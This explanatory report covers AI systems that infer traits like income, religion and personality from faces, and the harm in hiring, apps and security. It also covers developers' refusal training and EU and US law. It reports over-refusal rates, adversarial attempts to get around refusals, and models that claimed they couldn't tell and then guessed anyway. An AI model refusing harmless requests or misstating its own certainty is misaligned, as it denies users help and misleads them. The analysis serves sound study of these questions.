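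### The chance that a whole profile is right

Suppose a profile makes ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each claim would need about a 93% chance of being right for the whole profile to have an even chance of being correct. About 68% of profiles with 80% accuracy per claim would have at least eight correct claims, but a reader couldn't tell from the profile which ones were correct.

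The claims in a real profile are rarely independent, because one guess often leads to the next. This makes both completely correct profiles and almost entirely wrong ones more common, but the average is still eight correct claims out of ten.

Few attributes in the video study had an accuracy close to 80%. When Qwen-VL-Plus answered, it was right 75% of the time about gender, 41% about education, 39% about age, 35% about occupation, 26% about income and 16% about home district. At these rates, a profile covering all six attributes would have about 2.3 correct on average. If the errors were independent, fewer than 1 in 500 such profiles would have all six correct.

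## Where appearance-based profiles are used and whom they harm

Companies have built guesses based on people's appearance into job interviews, photo libraries and dating apps, and at least one has offered them to security agencies. A wrong guess about someone's income does little damage when that person reads it on a website and dismisses it. It matters more when an employer reads it or a program acts on it without human review. These products are easy to document, but there is much less evidence of how they have affected particular people, partly because few people ever learn what the program guessed about them.

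### Job interviews

In February 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bavarian Broadcasting published tests of Retorio, a program that scores job candidates on the Big Five personality traits from a video. In the first test, a white actress changed her appearance between recordings. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the program rated her less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Other changes of outfit and hair also changed her scores. *Danke for the Interview*, a 2021 summary of tests of hiring software, reports that pictures and bookcases in the background dramatically changed the assessments too.

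Some of the variation could come from the actress's delivery, since no one performs exactly the same way twice. But Retorio replied, according to Inverse, that its program takes such factors into account just as a normal interview does. That position is coherent if the scores are meant to predict how an interviewer would react, since a bookcase may well impress an interviewer. But the scores are then first impressions, and an employer who reads them as personality traits will be misled, because taking off glasses doesn't make anyone more conscientious.

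Retorio gave applicants a different account. Its *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to candidates, calls the assessment "unbiased" and compares the program to a colleague who isn't influenced by gender, skin colour or dialect. The reported results concern clothes, hair and backgrounds, so they don't contradict this. But an applicant who read the letter would hardly expect glasses to count, and a headscarf is often a sign of religion, which isn't on Retorio's list.

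Replacing many human interviewers with one program can make a bias harder for candidates to avoid, because interviewers disagree with one another. Suppose 30% of interviewers would mark a candidate down for wearing glasses, and she applies to ten companies. If each company picks its interviewer independently, the chance that all ten mark her down is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same program and it penalises glasses, she will lose points at every one. A common defence of these programs is that human interviewers are no better. In an article reproduced on downes.ca, a Retorio customer named Gray says the bigger question is whether people are better or worse judges of character. That is a fair question, but the disagreement among interviewers matters too.

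The video-interview company HireVue has stopped analysing faces. In 2019 the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. HireVue said it could measure candidates' "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence" and, according to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, that it collected tens of thousands of data points from each video. EPIC (2021) called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

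HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its screening, but SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that it had removed the feature in March 2020. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that criticism was part of the reason, and that the company denied doing anything illegal.

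According to HireVue's explanation, once the program had analysed what a candidate said, analysing the face barely improved its predictions. This is useful evidence, though it comes from internal research and the company had an obvious motive to prefer this explanation to admitting bias. Faces could still carry information that duplicates something in the words, but that would leave little commercial reason to analyse them.

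Hiring software can still judge candidates on first impressions after it stops analysing their faces. HireVue went on using candidates' intonation and behaviour, according to WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). *Danke for the Interview* describes a similar problem at MyInterview, whose software transcribed a reporter's answers as nonsense, including "Sociology, does it iron?", and still rated her a 73% match for the job. A spokesperson said the program had inferred her personality from her voice, not her words.

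It is hard to say how common video-based personality scores are in 2026. The computer scientist Helena Mihaljevic told HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, in 2023 that there were no precise surveys of how many companies used such tools or which tools they preferred. *Danke for the Interview* cites a 2019 survey in which 40% of companies used AI to help screen candidates, but that figure covers much more than video assessment. In a 2025 copy of its website, Retorio promotes its product for coaching sales and service staff. Odd feedback about glasses harms a trainee less than it harms a job applicant, unless the employer also uses the scores for promotions.

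Employers could also score the photographs that candidates post online without interviewing them. They might be drawn to this because personality estimates in the study of MBA graduates' LinkedIn pictures helped predict pay, but a company that hired on such estimates could be copying the preferences of earlier employers.

### Photo libraries and social media

Image models analyse many people's pictures without being asked to. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) looked for such models in the Android versions of TikTok and Instagram. They altered the phone's operating system to log what the apps' code was doing, then searched the logs for signs of a model, such as lists of numbers between 0 and 1.

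Researchers found a model in TikTok that estimated the age and sex of any face in front of the camera. It ran whenever the camera was on, even if the user hadn't chosen a filter, and the app saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone. To test the model, they put the phone in a dark room and spent two weeks showing it more than 40,000 faces on a screen.

The model was poor at judging children's ages. For babies and toddlers up to the age of two, the median estimate was 13. The reference ages are themselves guesses by annotators who looked at the pictures, but annotator error would not explain a gap this large. The median estimates did not match the reference ages until around age 40. Among younger people, the model's age estimates were more accurate for Asian faces than for others. Its guesses about sex were least certain for Black people.

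Instagram's model scored each picture for 512 "concepts", including objects, landmarks, activities and facial features. It ran when a user selected a picture for a Reel, Instagram's short-video format, before the user posted it. The app then picked the ten highest scores for further processing.

West and colleagues tested the facial concepts on computer-generated portraits. The figures below are AUCs, in per cent, for distinguishing pictures with a feature from pictures without it.

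| Concept | Asian men | Black men | Indian men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 80 | 86 | 86 | 94 |
| Sunglasses | 95 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Beard | 68 | 74 | 79 | 82 |

The model did best on white men for all three, but the program that drew the portraits may have given them clearer glasses and fuller beards. For blond hair, the model scored higher on Black men (96%) than on white men (72%), perhaps because blond hair stands out more against dark skin.

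The researchers also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and looked for concepts that scored higher for one group than for all the others. "Great wall of china" scored highest for Asian women and "businesssuit" for white men, which look like stereotypes, but "giraffe" also scored highest for white men and "rabbit" for Black men. When a model scores hundreds of concepts, some group has to come first on each, so a list like this will contain chance results as well as learned associations. A concept also needed an average score of only 0.15 out of 1 to make the list, so the app did not necessarily associate Asian women strongly with the Great Wall.

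West and colleagues did not find out what either app did with the results. In UW-Madison's *Popular social media mobile apps extract data from photos on your phone*, West says that Instagram keeps the data on the device and that the team had "no evidence it was accessed or sent". The team could have missed a transfer, because both apps seemed to run fewer functions when the researchers' monitoring tool was attached. It is documented that the apps produced labels and that some were wrong, but it is only suspected that those labels shaped anyone's advertisements.

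Google is more open about using pictures to learn about people. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its chatbot Gemini draw on a user's Google Photos library, email and other data. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes using Gemini in a tyre shop to find his number plate in a photograph. The plate is visible in the photograph, so anyone can check the answer. Gemini also recommended tyres, taking his family's road trips into account.

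Woodward, a Google vice-president, also gives a hypothetical example of how the feature can go wrong. Gemini might find hundreds of photographs of a user at a golf course and assume that the user loves golf, when the user goes there because of a son who plays. The photographs are strong evidence that the user is often at a golf course but much weaker evidence of why, and more photographs from the same course wouldn't make the reason clearer.

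*Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's paper on the feature (Venkatachary, 2026), lists related faults. Gemini may mistake a relative's interests for the user's own, such as a brother's love of heavy metal. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may also correctly infer that the user likes coffee shops but apply this too broadly, planning a whole trip to Australia around them, which Google calls "tunnel vision".

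A user's photo library includes pictures of friends and relatives who never turned the feature on. Google says in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that it may guess the ages and locations of the people who appear most often, and infer "insights related to your life".

### Dating apps

Tinder uses pictures to help people describe themselves. PetaPixel's *Tinder Wants to See Your Photos to Find Better Matches* (2025) reported that Chemistry, an opt-in feature that learns about users from the pictures on their phones, was already available in New Zealand and Australia. As of March 2026, Tinder planned to introduce camera-roll scanning in the United States that spring, according to 404 Media's *Tinder Plans to Let AI Scan Your Camera Roll*.

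Tinder's help page *Photo Insights* describes how the app suggests photos, interests and topics for a user's profile. A program on the phone sorts the user's pictures by quality and content. The app then temporarily uploads some of them to Tinder's servers and shares them with an outside AI provider, which looks for themes. Nothing is added to the profile unless the user agrees. Tinder warns that the suggestions may touch on religion or politics, and that the technology may misread a person's lifestyle.

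This is a fairly safe way to use an unreliable guess, because users see it first and can ignore a wrong suggestion, such as an interest in golf. But the protection appears to have narrowed. In a June 2026 version of the page, Tinder promised that users could review their insights and choose which to keep before the company used them. In a November version, Tinder promises a choice over what appears on the profile, and says separately that it will use insights to personalise the app and connect people with others. As far as the page reveals, a user could therefore reject "golf" and still be shown more golfers.

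### Security agencies

Faception, an Israeli start-up that attracted wide coverage in 2016, is the clearest example of character reading sold for security. Its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, said DNA determines personality and the face reflects it. According to the Daily Herald's *Terrorist?*, the company had built 15 classifiers for types including terrorists, paedophiles, geniuses and poker players, and claimed 80% accuracy for certain traits. The company also said it had signed a contract with a homeland security agency.

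ISRAEL21c's *Terrorist or criminal?* describes a test in which Faception picked the four players it thought most likely to win a 50-person amateur poker tournament. Two of them were among the three finalists. Four random picks would do at least that well only about 1.4% of the time, so the result is some evidence that the picks were better than chance. But the company chose which test to publicise, and if it had run several, one good result would be much less surprising. Faception's program could also have used age or sex, if experienced players at that tournament tended to be men of a certain age.

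Even if the 80% figure were right, the program would be useless for finding terrorists because they are rare. If one person in 100,000 is a terrorist, and the program correctly classifies 80% of terrorists and 80% of everyone else, a flagged person has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being a terrorist. *Hide your face?* (2016), a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, calls the reported sale unsurprising and remarks that governments will buy "remarkably bad snake-oil".

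A company offered trait-inference software to security services and said that one had bought it. The agency was unnamed, so outsiders could not check whether it used the software or what happened to anyone the software flagged.

Police forces widely use face recognition, which matches a face to a name or another picture rather than inferring character from it. A match is either right or wrong. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a program wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter, and the mistake was discovered because he plainly wasn't the man in the shop's video. Someone whom a program labels a likely terrorist has no similar way to disprove the label, because he can't produce evidence that he will never commit a crime. Wrongful arrests like Williams's are good reasons to worry about how officers use a computer's output, but they don't show that police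 are inferring character from faces.

### How a guess harms someone

A false label does more damage once it is shared, because a guess can come to be treated as fact without anyone lying. Suppose a model writes that a woman "may be Hindu" because she is standing outside a temple. Another program shortens this to "religion: Hindu" when it fills in a database. Another company then receives the database without the photograph or the word "may", and treats the entry as something the woman reported.

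Google's privacy page describes how inferences from photos can pass between services, though it does not document a case of harm. Google says it never uses personal data in Google Photos for advertising unless the user shares it with other services that support ads. If the user connects Photos to Search, Search may use some of the data to personalise content, including ads. Google may also train its models on inferences drawn from a connected library, though not directly on the pictures. Connecting the services is optional, but users who agree to share holiday pictures may not realise that they can also be sharing inferences about themselves.

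Errors also affect some groups more than others. If a program is wrong about 5% of people in a group of 900 and 25% of people in a group of 100, its overall error rate is 7%. That may seem acceptable to a buyer, but members of the smaller group are five times as likely to get a wrong result. Using TikTok's model for age checks would put children at risk, because an app that relied on it to keep young children out would let many of them in. This would probably happen more often with children who aren't Asian. The researchers note that TikTok has alluded to such age checks in statements to the US Congress.

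Some labels can endanger people even when they are wrong. A violent relative who believes a man is gay may attack him whether or not it's true, and so may the police in a country where gay sex is a crime. Because straight men are so much more common, a program with the accuracy that Wang and Kosinski reported for a single photograph would probably expose more straight men than gay men to this danger. The fear is well founded, but the studies of orientation measured accuracy and didn't follow what happened to anyone. Inferring extremism from appearance does have a precedent in the Guantánamo files, where human analysts counted a cheap watch as a sign of al-Qaeda training.

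People who know or suspect that a program is judging them may change how they look. In a video interview this can be as easy as sitting in front of a bookcase, though that gives no advantage if every candidate does it. Other changes are harder. A candidate who would score better without glasses may need them to read the questions, and someone whom a model classifies as poor because of a worn jacket may not be able to afford another. People can do little about their age or the shape of their face, which also affect models' judgements.

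A person contesting a guess can fail at any of several steps. They first have to learn that a program made a guess and find out what it was. Then they have to show that it is wrong, which is simple for a date of birth but very hard for conscientiousness. Finally, someone has to correct every copy of the record. Job applicants usually fail at the first step because they receive only a rejection. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine by Group Lima* lets the public try a program that scores personality from faces, but applicants can rarely test the version an employer uses. Even when a user notices and corrects a mistake, the program may repeat it. Venkatachary gives the example of someone who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

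A correct guess can also do harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, interviewed 17 people in China about what models can infer from the videos they post. One had sent a model a picture of a pigeon, and the model had named the street where it was taken. Another feared that men who learned she was in the same city would harass her through private messages. More accurate models would reduce the harm from false labels but increase the harm from correct guesses. One participant pointed out that when a model misidentifies a landmark, the error protects the person who filmed it.

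### What people think of it

The largest study of opinion on this subject is *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, by Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022). They asked 3,745 people whether a program should draw various conclusions from a portrait, either to choose advertisements or to help decide whom to hire. Participants rejected inferences about trustworthiness and likability in both settings. They accepted inferences about gender and skin colour for advertising but not for hiring.

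The participants also explained their answers in writing. Some asked whether a face contains enough evidence for the inference, and others asked whether making that inference would do good or harm. A more accurate program would address only the first objection. The difference between advertising and hiring is consistent with the second, because a face shows skin colour equally well in both settings and only the consequences change.

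The 17 interviews give a better sense of what people fear, though they are too few to show how common a view is, and many participants were students. Eight worried that strangers could use a model to identify them and track them down. Seven worried about companies or scammers exploiting the information. One participant imagined posting a video from the Batu Caves, a Hindu shrine in Malaysia, and being profiled as a local Indian who likes Buddhism. Fourteen thought models were good at working out locations, while 11 expressed or implied doubt about guesses about things like income, occupation and education, which roughly matches what the accuracy tests found.

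Ten of the 17 already held back some of what they filmed or posted, and seven blurred or cut parts of it. They had mixed feelings about whether this worked. One said of such precautions, "I don't know if it's reliable, but psychologically it feels effective." Another thought hiding information in a several-minute video took so much effort that many people give up some of their privacy.

People may accept these systems partly because they don't know about them. *Impressively Scary* (West, Cagiltay and colleagues, 2025) showed 21 American social media users the actual TikTok and Instagram models and let them watch the labels change in real time. The participants had expected the apps to analyse what they posted and liked. They objected to TikTok analysing the camera's view without telling them, and found Instagram's 500 labels excessive and hard to explain. Of the 17 who answered a later survey,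 eight said they had changed their behaviour. These are self-reports from volunteers at one university, and people who have seen a startling demonstration may feel they ought to have changed something.

People's opinion of these systems can also depend on the result they receive. In an experiment at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), an AI avatar interviewed people for a job. TUM's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color* reports that their trust in the AI was consistently high at first, but that this changed after every applicant was rejected. The study examined the avatar's appearance, not the applicants', but it suggests that surveys of people who have never lost anything because of such a system may overstate how far they would accept it.

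### Descriptions for blind people

The strongest case for letting models describe people is that it helps those who can't see the picture. In 2023 OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people, on a version that used GPT-4V to describe photographs. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, users wanted to know what the people they met looked like, and what they looked like themselves. Sighted people get this information by looking around a room or in a mirror. A model that refused to describe anyone would avoid stereotypes, but it would do so by withholding this information from people who can't see it for themselves.

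Most of what a blind user needs from a description is observable. "A woman of about 60 in a green raincoat, laughing, with a guide dog" includes an estimate of age and a judgement about gender, either of which could be wrong, but the rest is visible. Cues to a person's identity are also useful. If a man at a party is wearing a clerical collar, a sighted guest will notice it and draw a conclusion. A blind guest should have the same chance, which the model can provide by mentioning the collar.

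An unsupported guess about a person in a photograph is harder for a blind user to catch than for almost anyone else, because they have only the description. A sighted user who reads that a man "looks untrustworthy" can look at the photograph and see that he is squinting into the sun. A blind user might still want to know what first impressions sighted people would form, and a model could reasonably answer that question if it made clear that it was predicting other people's reactions.

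## What developers' rules and the law forbid

Rules restrict both what a model may say about a person and what a company may do with the answer. A developer can train its chatbot to refuse when a user asks for a stranger's religion, and can forbid customers to ask in its terms of use. A regulator can fine a company that collects such guesses. Most of these rules protect a short list of sensitive attributes, such as religion and sexual orientation. Income, hobbies and temperament get much less protection, although models guess them just as readily.

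### OpenAI's two categories

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which reports the safety testing of GPT-4V, sets out the company's rule on ungrounded inference. Its examples are the questions "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?", asked about a person in a picture. Early versions of the model often produced stereotypes when testers made them choose between options and explain the choice. Open questions also caused problems, as when a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture and an early version focused on her weight.

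OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences. It took examples from its testers, had people review them, and taught the model to answer questions like "What is this person's personality type?" with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." In internal tests after this training, the model refused 100% of these requests, though only half of the refusals had the short, plain style that OpenAI wanted.

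The 100% is less informative than it looks, because a model that refused every question about every person would get the same score. The measure covers only requests that should be refused, so it doesn't show whether the model would still answer "what job does she have?" about a woman in a nurse's uniform on a hospital ward, where the picture contains good evidence. OpenAI called refusal a conservative approach and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk situations.

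GPT-4V also refused most questions about "sensitive traits" such as age and race, but for a different reason, since a photograph does contain some evidence of age. OpenAI had found the model about equally accurate across groups, but pointed out that equal accuracy doesn't prevent harm if someone misuses the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) separates the two categories more sharply, although it applies them to voices instead of pictures. Ungrounded inferences are about traits a listener could not determine from the recording alone, such as the speaker's intelligence, politics, religion, occupation or race. Sensitive trait attribution covers traits a listener could plausibly determine from the recording, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for the first kind and to hedge its answers to the second, for example by saying that the speaker sounds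 like they have a British accent.

The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. Both figures combine the two kinds of request, so the remaining 16% could be guesses about intelligence, needless refusals to describe an accent, or some of each. Race also changed category between the two cards, from a sensitive trait in pictures to an ungrounded inference in voices. This is reasonable because the categories depend on the evidence in a picture or recording, but it means that a list of forbidden topics for one medium can't be copied to the other.

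OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, gives scores for pictures again. It reports separate results for ordinary requests and for adversarial ones, which testers write to get around the model's training. These are the shares of requests that each model handled correctly:

| Requests for ungrounded inferences | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Adversarial | 92% | 81% | 82% |

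A refusal rate measured on single requests overstates the protection against a user who tries repeatedly. If five adversarial attempts had independent chances of success, at least one would get a guess from o3 about 34% of the time (1 − 0.92⁵) and from o4-mini about 65% of the time. The true figures are probably lower because real attempts resemble one another.

### What the 2026 documents say

OpenAI's newer system cards include less about this subject. The card for GPT-5.5 and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe picture tests that use disallowed combinations of text and image, but neither description mentions ungrounded inference. OpenAI may well still run the older test, but without a published score, outsiders can't tell whether the newest models guess more or less than o3 did.

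OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, doesn't settle the matter either. It says the assistant must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, but its examples concern phone numbers, home addresses and the like. The privacy section deals only with looking up facts about people, not with making them up. An August 2026 update, announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarifies how the assistant should treat false or unsupported premises. That could help when a user asks a question that assumes a stranger is dishonest, but the announcement doesn't discuss photographs.

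The terms customers accept are more explicit. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and list "inferring sensitive attributes" as one example. They also prohibit inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting crime solely from someone's traits or a profile.

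Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its models in systems that categorise people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophical outlook, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It also prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent. Employers may use the models to screen or rank candidates, but a qualified person with the power to change the result must review it, and candidates must be told that AI was involved.

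Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on guessing traits from pictures. It bars using biometrics without legally required consent, and making automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment without human supervision. Asking a Google model whether a stranger looks wealthy, and doing nothing with the answer, would probably break neither rule.

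*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. It found that the terms varied substantially in strictness and detail, and that they left legitimate researchers, including those who run psychological studies, unsure of what they may do. OpenAI's current policies, for example, allow research and model evaluation but forbid "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher who wants to know whether a model stereotypes people has to ask it the kind of question that the policies discourage.

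Terms of use are contracts between a developer and its customers. If a customer breaks them, the developer can close the account, but the person in the photograph isn't a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it.

### Features that companies removed

Two companies took a simpler approach with older image models and stopped them from making some inferences. In February 2020 Google emailed developers that its Cloud Vision service would stop labelling people "man" or "woman" and use "person" instead. According to Business Insider, which saw the email, Google said it was making the change because appearance does not reveal a person's gender, and cited its principle against reinforcing unfair bias.

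In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft dropped emotions partly because, it said, experts don't agree on what an emotion is, and the link between an expression and a feeling varies between situations, regions and groups of people. That argument doesn't apply to facial hair, which anyone can see, so the list mixed unfounded guesses with observations. Microsoft kept the features available for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

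Deleting a label works well when a program has a fixed list of outputs, but a chatbot has no such list. Four years after Google removed the labels "man" and "woman", They See Your Photos was using Google's vision service to produce paragraphs about strangers' religion and income.

### Refusal, abstention, hedging and retraining

Developers train a model to recognise requests it should refuse, but this training leaves its associations between people's appearance and their lives in place, and the model can draw on them in other tasks. This is how the models that Datta and colleagues tested could refuse to say who was gay but still edit faces to look gay. Developers can train a model to refuse more kinds of request, but they have to think of them first, and some, such as requests to write a story, are usually harmless.

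Models also refuse harmless requests, which developers call over-refusal. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) measures it by the share of harmless requests that a model carries out, using prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The o1 model scored 93% on the standard set. In the April 2025 card, o3 scored 84% and o4-mini 81%, so they refused roughly one harmless request in six and one in five, respectively. The test prompts are meant to resemble dangerous ones, so these refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. The prompts are also text only, and OpenAI has published no equivalent figure for photographs of people, where over-refusal affects blind users most.

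A model can decline to guess and still pass on the evidence, for example by replying "the picture doesn't show her job, but she is wearing a green apron and standing behind a counter." In the earlier tests, a single sentence in the prompt could make models abstain considerably more often, but some models said they couldn't tell and then guessed anyway. A very cautious model also gives fewer correct answers, as GPT-4o mini did in the study of published videos.

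OpenAI has generally been moving away from flat refusals. Its card for GPT-5 describes a change to "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can, and reports that the change made answers both safer and more helpful. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors and adds fewer excessive caveats. Fewer caveats could be a problem in descriptions of strangers, where a caveat may be the only sign that a claim is a guess.

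Hedged wording suits attributes for which the picture contains some evidence, such as age. "She looks about 60" gives an estimate and makes clear that it is based on her appearance. Hedging works badly for honesty or religion, because "he may be dishonest" still makes readers suspect him, and the "may" can get lost when someone copies the claim. Models' stated confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy, so a reader can't assume that "probably" marks a better guess than "possibly".

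Developers can also retrain a model so that its guesses differ less between groups. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants*, Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this on open models and found that further training best balanced reducing gender bias with keeping the model's other abilities. This is useful for a model that has to choose, but it makes the guesses more even without giving them a better basis. For example, a model would show no gender bias if it called half of all men and half of all women dishonest.

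When the picture doesn't show an attribute, declining to guess and describing what is visible seems the best of the four methods. Refusal is more defensible when even a correct answer could endanger someone, as with sexual orientation. Retraining is still worth doing in both cases, because only it can change the associations that appear in the model's stories and other indirect tasks.

### The EU's ban on biometric categorisation

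The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning guesses about people from their appearance. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits selling or using systems that categorise individual people, on the basis of their biometric data, to infer any of these:

- race
- political opinions
- membership of a trade union
- religion or philosophical convictions
- sexual orientation or sex life

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The ban also covers inaccurate systems, so a program that guessed religion no better than chance would still be illegal.

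OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* paraphrases the ban for customers and mentions an exception for lawfully acquired data "in a context such as authorized law enforcement". The Act's exception is more specific and covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement. A developer may therefore label faces by apparent ethnicity to check that its training data represent everyone.

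The ban's scope depends largely on the term "biometric data", which the Act defines as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It gives facial images as an example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, adds that the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act omits that condition, which suggests that a program can break the ban without being able to recognise anyone. This is uncertain because one of the Act's introductory recitals says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR.

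Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers, for example, a system that analyses the faces in people's social media photographs to guess their politics and send them targeted messages. It does not cover categorisation by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves or crosses, or by social media activity. The guidelines do not bind courts, though regulators are likely to follow them.

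A guess can therefore fall outside the ban because of what it infers or what evidence it uses. Wealth, hobbies, honesty and intelligence aren't on the list of banned attributes, so a program may infer them even from the shape of a jaw without breaking Article 5(1)(g). The ban also covers only guesses based on biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a program that infers someone's politics from a bookshelf or religion from a necklace, although the result could be just as sensitive and is more likely to be right.

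This distinction is hard to apply to a vision-language model, which processes the face, the necklace and the bookshelf together. The model's own explanation is weak evidence of which one it used, since these explanations often include cues that made no difference. A regulator could test the system with edited images that keep the face but remove the necklace. If the guess stayed the same, the face or something else in the picture must have contributed to it.

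The Act also sets lighter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Their makers must manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. The proposal would not change Article 5(1)(g). Either date may have been superseded, so employers would need to check the timetable in force.

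### Inferred data under the GDPR

The GDPR covers many guesses that the AI Act's ban does not, because it applies to all personal data. It also gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. A company may process these only under a few exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that this protection extends to information someone can work out from other data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and the authorities published part of the declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Although a name is not itself a special category of data, the court held that the protection applied because a reader could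 deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. This leaves a company little room to argue that its program's guess reveals nothing because a face is much weaker evidence than a partner's name. A database entry that reads "religion: Hindu" is therefore very likely to need a special-category exception, even if a model invented it or inferred it from a temple in the background.

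Income and hobbies remain ordinary personal data. A company still needs a legal basis for processing them and must follow the GDPR's general principles. One is accuracy, which requires the company to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose. If a model wrongly records someone's income as €20,000, that person can ask for a correction and prove the error with a payslip.

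The duty is harder to apply to character. If a record lists a conscientiousness score of 3 out of 10, the company can reply that the record is accurate because the program did produce a 3. The UK's data protection regulator, which enforces a similar law, advises organisations to mark such outputs as statistically informed guesses instead of facts. A record marked this way is less misleading, but it still contains the score.

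In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that data protection law focuses on the data a company collects and gives people too little control over the conclusions the company draws from them. They propose rules for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify. Before making one, a company would have to show why the source data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

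The third requirement would stop most of the profiles discussed so far, because nobody has shown that those profiles are reliable. The first would matter even for an accurate program, since people may reasonably object to a company inferring their politics from their faces. One drawback of the proposal is that someone would have to decide which of the many inferences companies make about their customers are risky enough to need justifying in advance. Courts do not apply the proposal as a general test.

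### American rules

The United States has no federal law on inferring traits from photographs. Several state and city laws cover parts of the process, and each was written to address a different problem.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving further harm. Once a company has a valid release, the act doesn't limit what it can infer from the scan. The act also excludes photographs themselves, so courts must decide when analyzing a photograph counts as a scan.

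Courts have not all interpreted the act in the same way. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover numerical "face signatures" because they could not identify anyone. That reasoning would help the maker of a program that guesses character without recognising people. But in 2024 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss *Deyerler v. HireVue*, which job applicants brought over facial analysis that HireVue has since dropped.

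The closest American case to a dispute about trait inference relied on a much older kind of law. Massachusetts forbids employers to use lie detectors on job applicants, and defines them to include devices that help someone form an opinion about a person's honesty. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain had used video interviews with software that analysed facial expressions and scored candidates on qualities such as integrity. In February 2024 a federal judge ruled that the applicant had alleged enough for the claim to proceed, but did not decide whether the software was a lie detector.

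Rules on automated hiring mostly require notice or forbid discrimination. An Illinois law in force since 2020 requires employers to explain how AI will analyse a video interview and to get the applicant's consent first. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and required them to tell people when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Federal civil rights law lets applicants challenge a selection method that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex. The employer can defend the method by showing that it is related to the job.

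New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the overall median and calculates:

impact ratio = group's share above the median / highest share for any group

If 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 45/55, or 0.82. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the scores predict anything, and a tool that scored a large number of applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.

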